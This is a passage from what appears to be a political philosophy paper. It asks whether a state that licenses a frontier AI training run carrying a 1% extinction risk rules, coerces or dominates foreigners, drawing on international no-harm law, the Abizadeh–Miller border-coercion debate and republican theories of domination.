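Some of the Court's worries apply less to frontier AI. The Court stressed that emissions come from ordinary activities such as housing, transport and farming, and can't generally be traced to particular dangerous installations. F's training run is a single project by one firm that has a permit. The fallback of suing one's own state is also less useful in B. Portugal can cut its own greenhouse gas emissions, but B may have no frontier developers to regulate.

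The worry about numbers, however, applies in full, since A would owe duties to all 7.86 billion people outside its borders. But these duties might add little to what A must do. A must already protect its own residents, who face the same 1% risk, and any precaution that makes the system safe for them makes it safe for everyone else. A court that recognised the foreigners' claims would mainly allow more people to bring complaints. It might also stop A from justifying the risk by pointing to benefits that only its own residents enjoy. This reply is weaker for climate change, because a state can protect its residents with sea walls and air conditioning while continuing to emit.

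Even so, a judge who followed *Duarte Agostinho* would probably reject the claim, because A has no control over the people of B themselves.

Some legal scholars think technology is making the territorial approach untenable. Müller, in *States, Human Rights, and Distant Strangers*, points out that states can now interfere with people's rights abroad without sending anyone there, for example through cyberattacks, AI-generated deepfakes and automated weapons. If A used F's system to spy on or attack people in B, her argument would apply directly. An accident is a harder case because F isn't using its system against anyone in B, which makes it legally more like pollution than an attack.

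### What states owe one another

International law has a much older *no-harm rule*, which requires states to take reasonable care that activities under their control don't cause significant damage abroad. Its classic source is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that no state may allow the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada had to pay compensation and see that the smelter operated under controls.

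The rule's original wording would not help B much, since there is no clear and convincing evidence of an injury that has a 99% chance of never happening. But the rule has developed. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted draft articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles expressly cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, a description that fits F's training run well. They also require that the harm result from an activity's physical consequences, so an engineered disease would probably qualify, while a financial collapse would be more doubtful.

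The International Court of Justice confirmed the basic duty in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that customary international law requires states to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate, and that this includes regulating private companies. The Court also said that a state may act wrongfully by granting licences for fossil-fuel exploration. Such a licence resembles F's permit, although the opinion isn't binding and doesn't deal with AI. The Court did not hold that everyone harmed by a state's emissions is within that state's human-rights jurisdiction.

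That omission matters because A owes its duty under the no-harm rule to other states. In *Duarte Agostinho*, the European Court pointed out that in the texts on transboundary harm, the dangerous activity falls under one state's jurisdiction and its effects under another's. On this view, A can break the law by endangering the people of B, but only B has jurisdiction over them, so A's wrong is more like harming a neighbour than governing badly.

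The 2001 articles give outsiders procedural rights as well as a right not to suffer harm. A state that plans a hazardous activity should assess the risk, notify the states it may endanger and consult them if they ask. It should also inform the public at risk, including people abroad, and find out their views. If the consultations fail, the state may still go ahead, provided it takes the other states' interests into account. The people of B would therefore have a claim to a hearing before F's training run, but neither they nor their government could vote on it or veto it.

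### Jurisdiction without a vote

If a court placed the people of B under A's jurisdiction, A would have to protect their lives, and perhaps investigate if F nearly caused a catastrophe, but it wouldn't have to let them vote. The families in *Al-Skeini* wanted Britain to investigate the deaths properly, and the Court's finding of jurisdiction gave nobody in Basrah a claim to vote in British parliamentary elections. A tourist is within a state's jurisdiction as soon as she lands there, and a resident foreigner may be within it for decades, but the Covenant guarantees the right to vote only to citizens.

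Human-rights law has occasionally connected the right to vote with subjection. Denise Matthews lived in Gibraltar, a British territory that had no vote in European Parliament elections even though much European legislation applied there. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had violated her right to take part in free elections, mainly because this legislation affected people in Gibraltar just as laws from their own assembly did. Her case fits the legal-authority reading much better than it fits a claim based on danger, because the laws in question bound her, whereas F's permit imposes no law on the people of B.

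Conversely, if the people of B lost in court, that wouldn't show that they are not ruled. The European Court interprets a treaty that particular states agreed to, and it has to consider whether those states can predict their obligations. These are good reasons for a court to be cautious about jurisdiction, but they don't settle what political power is. A theory of democracy can include a relation of rule that no treaty covers, provided it explains what that relation consists in.

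## Is imposing a risk on foreigners a way of coercing them?

Many democratic theorists think that a state rules people by coercing them. It coerces a person if it uses force against her, authorises others to use it, or threatens her in order to change what she does. A state can do these things without a law that claims authority over her or a court that accepts jurisdiction, so it might coerce foreigners even if its laws don't bind them. The most influential argument that states coerce people who live abroad, including those who may never come near the border, is about border controls.

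### How a border coerces people who stay at home

In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argues that a state has no right to control its borders unilaterally. He starts from the democratic view that a state must justify its coercive power to everyone over whom it exercises that power, and must do so by giving them an actual part in the political process, not just reasons they could accept. Since border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, he argues, a state must share control of its borders with foreigners or get its authority from a wider democratic body in which they take part. He doesn't rely on the all-affected principle, although he thinks it would make his case easier.

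Abizadeh thinks coercion needs this justification because it invades people's autonomy. He follows Joseph Raz, who gives three conditions for autonomy. A person must have the mental capacities to form and pursue projects, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence, meaning that nobody subjects her to their will through coercion or manipulation. Coercion only sometimes damages her capacities or leaves her with too few options, but Abizadeh thinks it always invades her independence, even if she is a slave whose master allows her plenty of good options. The independence condition also explains why losing an option to another agent's deliberate act affects her autonomy differently from losing it to a natural disaster that nobody could prevent.

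Abizadeh distinguishes coercing someone from subjecting her to coercion. A state coerces a person only if its force or threats help to stop her from doing something she otherwise probably would have done. It subjects her to coercion even if the force or threats don't affect what she does. A prisoner who likes prison is subject to coercion, and so is one who fights off the guards and escapes. A law against murder subjects people to coercion whether they commit murder or have never wanted to. He argues that subjecting someone to coercion is enough to trigger the demand for justification.

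He defines coercive threats more exactly. Let P be whoever makes the threat, Q its target, D the deed P wants to stop, and X what P will do in response. P's threat subjects Q to coercion only if:

1. P communicates to Q an intention to cause X if she does D.
2. Q believes that doing D and suffering X would be worse for her than avoiding both, so that X gives her a reason not to do D.
3. P makes the threat because P believes that X gives her this reason.
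4. Q believes that P can cause X and intends to do so if she does D.

For P actually to coerce Q, she must also refrain from D, partly in order to avoid X.

The four conditions are necessary for coercion but not sufficient, since a friend who threatens to go home early if you start talking about politics would also meet them. Abizadeh therefore adds condition N, that the threat must invade Q's autonomy, and condition S, that X involves physical force against her. A threat that meets S as well as the others is coercive. He would also accept, in place of S, that X would leave Q without an adequate range of options or that it would take away an option fundamental to her life plans.

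Abizadeh infers from N and S that any threat of force that meets the four conditions invades autonomy. But if N is a separate test that a threat has to pass, N can't show that the threat passes it. In *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, a later reply to Miller, Abizadeh (2010) concedes that his wording was misleading and that the claim needs its own support. He supports it by arguing that a threat of force is a threat to use a person's body for purposes that are not hers, however many other options she keeps.

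Abizadeh applies the definition to Mexicans and Zambians in four situations. American agents physically stop some of them at the border. Others stay away because they fear punishment, others cross illegally, and the rest never intended to go. The United States authorises force against all of these people and threatens them all, so on his account it subjects them all to coercion and owes each of them a say, though not necessarily an equal one. He suggests giving the weakest rights to foreigners for whom entry has little value, stronger ones to those who need it to have adequate options, and perhaps the strongest to citizens.

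The threat conditions seem not to apply to a Zambian farmer who has never thought about American border law, because she presumably has no beliefs about what American officials would do to her. But Abizadeh also counts the authorisation of force as coercion in itself, and he argues in the 2010 reply that even a secret order would count. On his account, the farmer is subject to coercion because armed guards have instructions to stop her, whether or not she knows it.

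### Miller's distinction between coercion and prevention

Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, argues that border controls may restrict foreigners' freedom but don't entitle them to a democratic say. For Miller, to coerce someone is to force her to do some fairly specific thing, as a mugger does when he demands cash at knifepoint. A state that keeps someone out usually only *prevents* her from doing one specific thing and leaves her an adequate range of others. Miller accepts that prevention comes closer to coercion as it rules out more alternatives. He also accepts that officials coerce a migrant when they handcuff her and force her onto a plane, as Nguyen (2014) recounts in *The Debate of Immigration*. But he denies that a state coerces people simply by having a barrier they can't cross without permission.

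He gives the example of Peter, who wants to take Jane to a Thai restaurant. Jane says she will go with him to any restaurant except a Thai one. She has ruled out the option he wanted by threatening him with something he would dislike, but he can still choose among many other restaurants, and it would be strange to say he is subject to her will.

In another of Miller's examples, a Scottish landowner announces that anyone who sets foot on his remote island will be shot. Hardly anyone wants to go there. Miller calls this hypothetical coercion, because people would face coercion only if they chose a particular course of action. We would never contemplate most such actions, and he concludes, in a line Nguyen quotes, that "coercion that is purely hypothetical is not destructive of autonomy".

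Abizadeh agrees about Peter and Jane but thinks the example leaves out force, which is what makes state power troubling. If Jane threatens to kill Peter for going to the Thai restaurant, he has just as many other restaurants to choose from, but she is surely coercing him. Most people are no more likely to want to commit murder than to want to visit the landowner's island, and a murder law still threatens them with prison. Abizadeh also gives the example of a servant who is happy where she is but whose master would beat her if she tried to leave. If only obstacles to what people now want could invade their independence, she would be independent simply because she is content.

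Abizadeh traces Miller's mistake to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that general laws with known penalties don't coerce people who can avoid the penalties. But someone who obeys a law for fear of prison is still under threat of prison. Miller himself had made the same criticism of Hayek in 1989.

Abizadeh's most serious objection is that Miller's distinction would exempt most criminal law from democratic justification. Section 235 of Canada's Criminal Code makes life imprisonment the sentence for murder. It forbids one kind of act and leaves people free to do almost anything else, so in Miller's terms it merely prevents. Much of property law works the same way. If people have no claim to a say over laws that merely prevent, they have no claim to a say over these laws either. Abizadeh calls this "a straightforward abandonment of democratic theory".

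Abizadeh seems right that preventative threats can coerce, but his charge about criminal law is less conclusive. Miller can reply that Canadians have a claim to vote because they live under a whole body of enforced law, so no single prohibition has to generate the claim by itself. This reply is close to his standard case of subjection. It would also exclude the Zambian farmer and the people of B, who each face at most a few foreign policies.

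Miller repeated in his book *Strangers in Our Midst* that immigration controls are not necessarily coercive. *Dangerous Daydreams* (2024), on the Blog of the APA, argues that defenders of such controls imagine a world in which nobody resists them, citing the separation of migrant children from adults under the Trump administration in 2018. This is a good reason not to discuss borders as if they were restaurants, but it mainly shows that states coerce the migrants they catch, which Miller doesn't deny.

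### Reach, duration and importance

James, in *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, accepts that border laws are coercive but denies that everyone abroad is subject to them. He argues that a servant can be subject to her own master's coercion without being subject to that of a second master down the road, who would drive her off if she tried to join him. James lives near a maximum-security prison and doesn't think it coerces him when he cycles past. When he taught in such a prison, he had to submit to searches, but only because he wanted to go in. Border law reaches somewhat beyond the border, since travellers have to get passports and visas at home, but he doesn't think it reaches a Zambian with no plans to travel.

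He compares her to a Canadian woman who could fly to Colombia for an abortion, which Colombian law punished at the time. That law doesn't apply to her while she is in Canada. Abizadeh had answered a similar objection, about a Nigerian law against homosexuality, by saying that such laws are directed at people inside the country, while border laws are by nature directed at outsiders. The same reply partly works for the prison. Its guards would use force if James tried to walk in without permission, so in Abizadeh's sense he is subject to coercion as he cycles past. It is much less clear that this thin subjection gives him any claim to help run the prison.

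James also argues that coercion requires democratic justification only if people are subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. A tourist from a rich democracy chooses to enter a country and will soon leave, so her express consent is enough. A refugee at the border has no real choice, but her subjection to border control is normally temporary. The state owes her a strong justification that treats her as free and equal, but not a vote. Long-term residents have a claim to vote because the coercion they live under is ongoing and they can keep participating while it lasts. Abizadeh's argument, by contrast, seems to give French people looking for cheap beach houses a say in the border policy of Côte d'Ivoire.

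Miglino (2021), in *A Proposed Solution to the Democratic Boundary Problem*, would keep a wide demos for border policy, but wants a way to tell which coercion matters. He considers how important the affected part of life is, how many coercive decisions a person is under, and how long they last. A law punishing smoking with ten years in prison hardly disrupts the life of a tourist who stays for a few days. Speed limits last, but most people's life plans don't depend on how fast they may drive. A law requiring everyone to wear a uniform every day would matter a great deal even if it were the state's only law. Miglino infers that coercion matters when it is lasting and affects an important part of life, however many decisions are involved. Border controls meet this test because they permanently restrict freedom of movement, on which much else in a life depends.

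Exposure to F's system would seem to pass these tests more easily than border control does. The people of B haven't chosen it and can't escape it, it lasts as long as A permits such systems, and every other part of a life plan depends on staying alive. But James and Miglino use their tests to decide which cases of coercion give people a claim to a say, so passing them doesn't show that exposing people to a danger is coercion.

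### F's permit as a threat

Suppose A publishes its permit for F together with the estimate of a 1% chance of killing everyone. A has then told the people of B about a danger, but it hasn't communicated an intention to do anything to them *if* they act in a certain way, so it fails the first of Abizadeh's conditions for a threat.

His condition about Q's reasons fails as well. The people of B surely think dying would be worse than living, but this gives them no reason to avoid any particular action, because they face the same 1% risk whatever they do. A issues the permit to get the benefits of F's system, not to influence the people of B, and it might prefer that nobody in B had heard of F. The people of B may believe that A can endanger them, but not that A intends to kill them if they misbehave.

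The result is very different for the conditions that concern X, the possible outcome. A system that killed everyone would probably do it by physical force or something equally bodily, such as an engineered disease. Death would also leave people without an adequate range of options and destroy any option fundamental to their plans. This outcome is worse than anything a border guard threatens, but the risk meets none of the four conditions that make something a coercive threat.

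This mismatch may explain why the permit can seem coercive. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, argues that many theories of coercion focus almost entirely on the victim's situation and neglect what the coercer does. Someone in B who considers only her own situation may feel much as she would if A were holding a gun to her head. She might even put off having children or move her savings because of F. But people also move away from volcanoes without being coerced, and A isn't using her fear to get anything from her.

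The permit would become a threat if, as in the earlier variant, A told B that it would let F go ahead unless B closed its chip industry. All four conditions could then hold, with B's government as Q. A threat can be coercive even when the probability of harm is low, as when a robber's revolver has one bullet in a hundred chambers. Miller's distinction does little to support A's case, because "close your factories" and "don't make chips" demand the same conduct, and it is hard to believe that A coerces B if it uses one phrase and merely prevents if it uses the other. But an ordinary citizen of B can't close an industry, so the threat reaches her mainly through her government.

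Nuclear weapons involve both a threat and a risk. A state that promises to retaliate if attacked is making a conditional threat to influence its rivals. The same missiles might also go off by accident. An accident would kill people just as surely as retaliation would, but on Abizadeh's account of threats, only the promise to retaliate is coercive.

### Removing options without a threat

A state that locks someone in a cell coerces her even if it never threatens her. For coercion without a threat, Abizadeh requires an intentional act, or the effective authorisation of a future act by the state's agents, that normally deprives a person in advance of an option she would otherwise have had. Physical force against her body or the space in which she can move is enough. He leaves open whether other acts that remove options in advance also count, and in 2010 he repeats that they may, without saying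 which ones.

F's permit might seem to belong in this gap, since death removes every option a person has. A issues the permit intentionally. F is probably not A's agent, just as a licensed driver is not an agent of the state that issued the license, but that may not matter if issuing the permit is itself the coercive act.

The requirement of a "normal effect" is harder to meet, because there is a 99% chance that the permit will deprive nobody of anything. Border guards may rarely use force too, but they stand ready to use it on anyone who tries to cross. The 1% chance of deprivation, by contrast, depends on how F's system turns out and not on anything people in B try to do.

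One could reply that a policy of issuing such permits has a different normal effect from a single permit. If A allowed 69 training runs, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁹, or just over 50%. Extinction would then be more likely than not, so it would be odd to call it abnormal.

But even exposing people to certain death needn't involve coercion. Suppose A lets a firm build a dam that is sure to burst and drown a village across the border. A would be responsible for a terrible wrong, perhaps as bad as murder. Still, A doesn't seem to be coercing the villagers, because it isn't directing the flood at them or trying to stop them from doing anything. A sniper who shoots someone without warning does use force *against* her, and Abizadeh's account covers that case.

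Miglino holds that losing an option violates someone's autonomy in the relevant way only if another agent brings the loss about directly and intentionally. A man who can't buy an Aston Martin because the company has withdrawn the model has lost an option, but nobody has subjected him to their will. It would be different if somebody had decided that he was not to have one. By this standard the permit clearly isn't coercive, since A hopes that F's system will be safe.

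Abizadeh's contrast between deliberate acts and unpreventable natural disasters leaves more room for treating risk as coercion. A disaster caused by F would be neither deliberate nor unpreventable, because A doesn't want it but knows that it might happen and could rule it out. A defender of the people of B might therefore say that A gambles with their lives for its own purposes, much as someone who threatens force uses his victims' bodies for purposes that aren't theirs. The comparison is not quite right, because a mugger needs his victim, whereas F's system could bring A much the same benefits if nobody lived in B.

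A more modest suggestion is that A coerces foreigners by taking away their option of living free of this particular risk. That loss is certain and comes before any harm occurs. But every factory and airliner takes away a similar option from people nearby or below, and if that were coercion, coercion would mean little more than affecting people.

Miller's focus on options may give the people of B slightly more support. According to Abizadeh, Miller accepts that even prevention requires democratic justification if it leaves people without an adequate range of options. Being killed would leave the people of B with no options, but they keep nearly all of their options while they are exposed to the 1% risk, and A's permit doesn't forbid them to do anything.

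Abizadeh could still accept that the people of B should have a say. He says he restricts his argument to coercion for reasons of method, and that other forms of political power may also need justification. He also notes that independence closely resembles freedom from domination, which may better describe what the people of B lack.

### Force that protects the project

Although the permit itself coerces nobody in B, A would use force to protect F's project. Some people in B might try to stop the training run themselves by blockading the data centre in A or hacking F's computers. A's border guards and police would stop them if they could, and A's laws threaten them with prison. One could argue that A coerces the people of B because its force stops them from ending a project that may kill them. Abizadeh does not make this argument, though it can be inferred from his account. The closest he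 comes is a remark that laws claiming universal jurisdiction subject outsiders to coercive threats. He mentions the American Helms–Burton Act of 1996, which threatened foreign companies that traded with Cuba.

A's hacking law mostly fits the conditions. If it applies worldwide, A is threatening to imprison anyone who attacks F's computers, in order to deter them, and imprisonment involves force. Someone who is convinced that F will kill her might prefer prison to letting the run go ahead, so in her case the threat may not meet the condition about Q's reasons, but A's guards still have orders to stop her. James would object that the law doesn't reach the many people in B who would never consider sabotage. Abizadeh could treat them like the Zambians who never meant to cross the border.

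If so, A owes the people of B a say over its ban on sabotage. That doesn't automatically give them a say over the training run, but the two are hard to separate here. A can hardly justify to the people of B the force that protects F's project without justifying the project, just as it would be absurd to assess someone's locking people in a room without mentioning that he left the gas on.

But the argument seems to apply to almost everything in A. A's police would also stop foreigners from breaking into a school to change the lunch menu. If A owes people a say in whatever it forcibly keeps them from interfering with, then everyone in the world has a claim to a say in nearly all of A's affairs. Goodin reached the same conclusion about the all-affected principle. The argument would also apply to the asteroid example if A posted soldiers around its rocket, even though A did nothing to create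 that danger.

A defender could limit the argument to force that stops people from protecting their own lives. This version is more plausible, and it identifies a real grievance. States generally forbid their residents to take the law into their own hands, but a democracy gives its citizens courts and a vote in return. State A forbids the people of B to defend themselves against F without giving them access to its courts or a vote.

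But A could stop using and threatening force against the people of B, just as it could repeal the laws that bind them, without making them any safer. For example, it could drop its ban on sabotage and withdraw its guards while F moves its computers to a bunker that nobody from B could reach. The people of B would still have their main complaint, so that complaint can't be about coercion.

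## Does an unchecked power to endanger people dominate them?

A person can be unfree even if nobody uses force against her or threatens her. This is the central claim of republicanism, a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Its standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master lets him do whatever he likes, and perhaps always will, but could change his mind at any time and for any reason, and nobody would stop him. Republicans think the slave is unfree because he acts only by permission, even if the master never whips him.

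They call his condition *domination*, which means being exposed to another's power to interfere in one's choices without any control over that power. Domination requires neither a law nor a threat, so state A might dominate the people of state B even though it neither binds nor coerces them.

### Pettit's definition

Philip Pettit, a philosopher who did much to revive the republican idea of freedom, defines domination in terms of interference in *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026), a draft for a seminar at New York University. On his account, one agent interferes with another's choice if it removes an option, replaces it with a different one, misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these things. An agent dominates the chooser if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. For example, an employer who could fire a worker for speaking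 out about the government dominates her even if the employer lets her say what she likes at election time, because she can speak only with the employer's permission.

For Pettit, domination is clearly objectionable when it affects a person's *basic liberties*, the choices that matter for living well in her society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. She needs only enough security in these choices to look other people in the eye without their power to interfere giving her good reason to fear or defer to them. Pettit calls this the eyeball test. It allows for some trivial interference, and for cases where fear of being shunned keeps the rich in check without any help from the law.

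In Pettit's earlier work, power is dominating when its holder can use it at will and with impunity. An agent has power *at will* if it can interfere whenever it pleases, without needing independent justification. It has power *with impunity* if it faces no significant penalty and doesn't have to answer to its victims or anyone else. These conditions explain why republicans care so much about law. A stranger on the street may be strong enough to stab you, but in a country with working police he can't expect to get away with it, whereas the kind master could harm his slave without being punished.

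### Self-driving cars and infected offices

Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) apply this theory to risk in *Dominating Risk Impositions*. They define imposing a risk as creating or raising the likelihood that something bad happens to someone else. They start with two cases that the *New York Times* reported.

In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of Google's self-driving cars, throwing rocks at them and waving guns. One of the cars had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a Mr O'Polka. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," Mr O'Polka's wife complained.

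In March 2020, cleaners at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that their contractors had made them clean rooms without telling them that people infected with the coronavirus had been there. Amazon had taken great care to inform and protect its own tech and finance staff. Ms Carrion, who had been through something similar at Citigroup, asked who guaranteed her safety.

Neither the O'Polkas nor Ms Carrion was physically harmed. Others were, including a woman in Tempe, Arizona, whom an experimental self-driving car hit and killed. Maheshwari and Nyholm think those who were harmed and those who weren't have the same complaint, which is that someone else had unchecked power to decide how safe they would be. They say that imposing a risk on people dominates them if it makes their safety depend on the imposer's will, or if it is an exercise of arbitrary power over which safe options they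 have. People can be dominated in this way even if no harm follows, just as the kind master dominates his slaves even if he never whips them.

They list power differences, dependency and arbitrariness as the features of a dominating risk. Ms Carrion could not have exposed her contractors to the virus without risking her job, which is a difference in power. But they also say that two drunk drivers can dominate each other as equals, so their account requires power over someone, not necessarily more power than that person has. Dependency is how hard it is to get away. A swimming coach exposes learners to some risk, but a learner can easily find another coach. Ms Carrion would have had to give up her income. Power is arbitrary when those under it don't control it. The car companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona, where the rules were lax and nobody had to consult the residents.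 Arbitrariness comes in degrees, depending for instance on how reliable the safeguards are.

The people of B seem to have all three complaints in a stronger form. They have no comparable developer with which to endanger A, they can't move anywhere that F's system couldn't reach, and A doesn't have to ask them. Mr O'Polka could at least vote in Arizona. But if he is dominated anyway, a vote isn't enough to prevent domination, and F may dominate the citizens of A too. The people of B thought their grievance was specific to them, but the account would then describe one that nearly everyone on Earth shares.

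Pettit has a test that may tell the two groups apart. A state avoids dominating its citizens if they control it well enough, and on equal enough terms, that those who lose a decision can attribute it to bad luck rather than to a hostile or indifferent will. His example is someone who learns that the state will build a prison in her neighbourhood. A voter in A who opposed F's permit may have to accept it as bad luck, provided A's democracy works well. Someone in B has no reason to, because A's institutions could have ignored her completely and still worked as designed.

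The case of B also avoids a difficulty with Ms Carrion's case. Employers often dominate cleaners already, so perhaps the virus was only one more thing her employer could do to her. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that a new risk can deepen existing domination or extend it to another part of life. The people of B have no dealings with F, so the risk alone would have to create the domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm think it can, since a terrorist doesn't need to threaten people repeatedly to dominate them.

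### Is imposing a risk a claim to authority?

The domination account builds on four others, which mostly discuss two invented cases. In one, a drunk driver speeds past you without hitting you. In the other, a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you are asleep, and the gun doesn't go off. Aaron James thinks you have an interest in avoiding exposure to certain risks, especially when you can't control the exposure. So your friend may not put the gun to your head, even though you may do so yourself. Rahul Kumar says that the driver takes your life in his hands without justification, and so violates your legitimate expectation that drivers will keep the danger within acceptable limits.

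Maria Paola Ferretti argues that risks take away freedom in a more ordinary sense, by shrinking the set of options a person can enjoy together. She suggests that giving people other options might compensate them. Maheshwari and Nyholm object that people may be just as dependent after being compensated. For example, if A gave everyone in B free use of F's system, they might still depend on A as much as before, just as people with a generous master are still under his power.

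John Oberdiek comes closest to saying that exposing people to risk is a way of ruling them. He holds that someone who imposes a risk on another person claims authority over her life, particularly over the range of options that makes her autonomous. He compares a risk to a death trap in her path, which leaves her fewer safe ways to go even if she never steps on it.

The legal-authority reading of subjection wouldn't include the people of B just because F and A claim authority over them in Oberdiek's sense. Beckman, who defends that reading, means by authority a claim to tell people what they ought to do, and in granting the permit F doesn't tell anyone in B to do anything. Oberdiek means the authority each of us has over our own life, which the risk-imposer wrongly treats as his. A joyrider similarly treats your car as his to drive, but he doesn't govern you. Oberdiek's account plausibly explains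 why F's gamble wrongs the people of B, but it doesn't show that anybody rules them.

Maheshwari and Nyholm have a different objection, that the companies in their two cases really hold power and don't merely presume to. This seems to confuse power with moral authority. Google was able and legally free to test its cars in Chandler, but Oberdiek would dispute that it had the moral authority to gamble with a child's life. Still, the objection shows what is new in the domination account, which concerns the power itself and not what its holder presumes.

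### Does everyone dominate everyone?

Most adults can endanger somebody. A frisbee player in a park might hit a passer-by who never agreed to the game, and a driver could kill a pedestrian. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that the domination in such cases counts against the activity, but that the benefits often outweigh it. They think the benefits don't outweigh it in the cases of the cars and the cleaners.

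This reply concedes too much. A will say that F's system promises much larger benefits than frisbee does, and the people of B will then have to argue about whether those benefits justify the risk, which is the argument they hoped to avoid. The reply also fits badly with another remark by Maheshwari and Nyholm, that domination is likely to make a risk impermissible regardless of its benefits.

A better answer is that frisbee players and drivers don't act with impunity. Drivers need licences and usually insurance, and anyone they injure can sue. Accidents still happen, but Pettit requires only adequate security. This answer implies that a drunk driver might not dominate anyone where the police enforce the law well, although Maheshwari and Nyholm say he does. That seems acceptable, since he is still reckless even if he dominates no one.

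The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 book Pettit answers in his seminar paper, raises the same worry about groups. If all your neighbours joined forces, they could interfere with you. So if the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, every possible coalition of your neighbours already dominates you. The state can't solve this, because any body strong enough to restrain both the state and your neighbours would also have power over you. Kolodny concludes that on the republican view nobody can escape domination.

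Pettit replies that a dominating agent might come to exist even if no existing agent can interfere. Suppose you walk into a café full of hostile racists. If each of them knows that the others would back him up if he told you to leave, the group dominates you. If they don't know this about one another, they have the means to drive you out but not, strictly speaking, the power. You might still come to be dominated, and that possibility deserves worry in proportion to its likelihood.

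This reply works quite well for frontier AI. A has F, the computers and an office that could issue the permit tomorrow, so A can expose the people of B to the risk. A state without chips or engineers might acquire them one day, but it doesn't dominate B in the meantime. The people of B are therefore not under the power of all governments just because any of them might eventually host a dangerous developer.

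But the reply depends on what the powerful know. Suppose F's managers sincerely believe that AI could never kill anyone, and F never tests its system for dangers. If the system is as dangerous as before, F has the means to endanger people but doesn't know it, and on Pettit's account it doesn't dominate them. A firm could then escape the charge of domination by remaining ignorant. Perhaps Pettit could say that a firm which suspects a danger and looks away knows enough. That would cover Anthropic, which has warned investors in writing of catastrophic risks, but not a firm of sincere sceptics who turned out to be wrong.

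### Two meanings of a 1% chance

Pettit insists that domination doesn't depend on how likely the powerful are to interfere. People may worry more as interference becomes more likely, but they can object to being in someone's power even when the likelihood is tiny. This may not mean that the 1% in the running example is irrelevant, though.

But F differs from a master who has a 1% chance of deciding to kill his slave. The slave dies if the master decides to kill him, so all the uncertainty is about the master's will, and republicans object to having one's life depend on another's will. In the running example, A has already decided, and the uncertainty is about what F's system will do. A is more like someone rolling a hundred-sided die than like a master, because it can choose whether the people of B run the risk but not whether they live.

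So the answer depends on what the interference is supposed to be. If it is killing people, A can't do it at will, at least not by issuing this permit. If it is exposing them to a risk, A has full control over it, but how serious the interference is then depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of killing all 8.2 billion people were one in a billion, the expected number of deaths would be about eight, and the exposure of any one person would arguably be too trivial to count. By contrast, a master who can kill his slave at will dominates him even if the chance that he will decide to do so is one in a billion.

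Exposure to F's system is not obviously interference. According to Pettit, one way to replace an option is to ensure that choosing it raises the probability of some harm. The cars in Chandler did this by making it more dangerous to walk down the street than to stay at home. F's system, however, adds the same 1% risk of extinction to everything a person in B could do, including staying at home. But Pettit allows that options differ if they differ in a way that matters to the chooser, and having a child under a 1% risk of extinction may well differ in that way from having one without it. The people of B can therefore argue that A has replaced their options with worse ones, but their case is much less clear than Mr O'Polka's.

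A's lack of any wish to harm them is a weak defence, because the master dominates if he could interfere, even if he doesn't intend to. Maheshwari and Nyholm allow interference to be negligent or reckless as well as intentional. Pettit requires more awareness than that, but A knows about the 1% risk and issues the permit deliberately.

A might say instead that it doesn't act with impunity, because its own people face the same 1% risk. But sharing the risk doesn't give B's people any control over A, just as a drunk driver's victims have no control over how he drives even though he may also die in the crash. The shared danger does limit what A can do with its power. A master can punish one slave and spare the rest without hurting himself, so slaves learn to watch his moods and flatter him. Maheshwari and Nyholm consider this need for *ingratiation* a typical effect of dominating risks. An accident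 with F's system can't single anyone out. A farmer in B may have good reason to fear such an accident, and so fail the part of Pettit's eyeball test that concerns fear. But she passes the part that concerns deference, because she has no reason to flatter F's director when nothing she says to him will change her own 1% risk.

B's government is in a more awkward position because it may want A to refuse the permit or to share what F knows about the dangers. So it may hold back criticism of A on other matters to stay on good terms.

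Suppose A refuses the permit out of concern for everyone. The people of B are now safe from F, but in republican terms they are no freer, because A could change its mind next year. On the legal and coercive accounts of subjection, the reverse is possible, since A could release the people of B from its laws and its force while leaving them in danger. Many people in B would happily settle for safety under A's power, and a republican can agree that staying alive comes first. But if their complaint is about domination, A would have to give up the power to decide alone, however carefully it used that power.

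### Is it the state or the person that A dominates?

Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, extends the theory to relations between countries. He wants each people to control its own state, and no people to be at the mercy of outside powers such as stronger states, terrorist networks or multinational companies. For example, a multinational dominates a country if it can get the corporate tax rate cut by threatening to move elsewhere.

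Pettit thinks an international order should protect states' *sovereign liberties*. Like individuals' basic liberties, these must be choices that everyone who holds them can exercise together. They don't include making a one-sided contribution to "global bads" such as climate change or antibiotic-resistant bacteria. He also wants clear limits on what a state may license.

F's permit seems a good candidate for such a limit. If 69 states each licensed one such run, extinction would be more likely than not, so states can't all safely exercise this liberty together. If so, other countries would not dominate A by agreeing on rules that forbid such permits. This partly answers the worry that foreigners would take over one of A's industries, because they would control only the decisions that A had no right to make alone.

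Pettit's explanation of why it is bad to dominate a people is less helpful to B. He thinks dominating a state is bad only because a state that gives in to outside pressure passes that pressure on to its citizens, who then no longer fully control their own laws. Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni, whose republican internationalism Pettit is largely sympathetic to, likewise think that a free people must be free from domination both by outsiders and by its own state.

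This explanation fits the variant of the running example in which A threatens to let F proceed unless B closes its chip industry, because A's power would then shape B's laws. If A simply permits F without making a threat, B's parliament can still pass any law it wants, although none of those laws will protect anyone from F. If the permit dominates anybody, it probably dominates the people of B directly rather than through their state.

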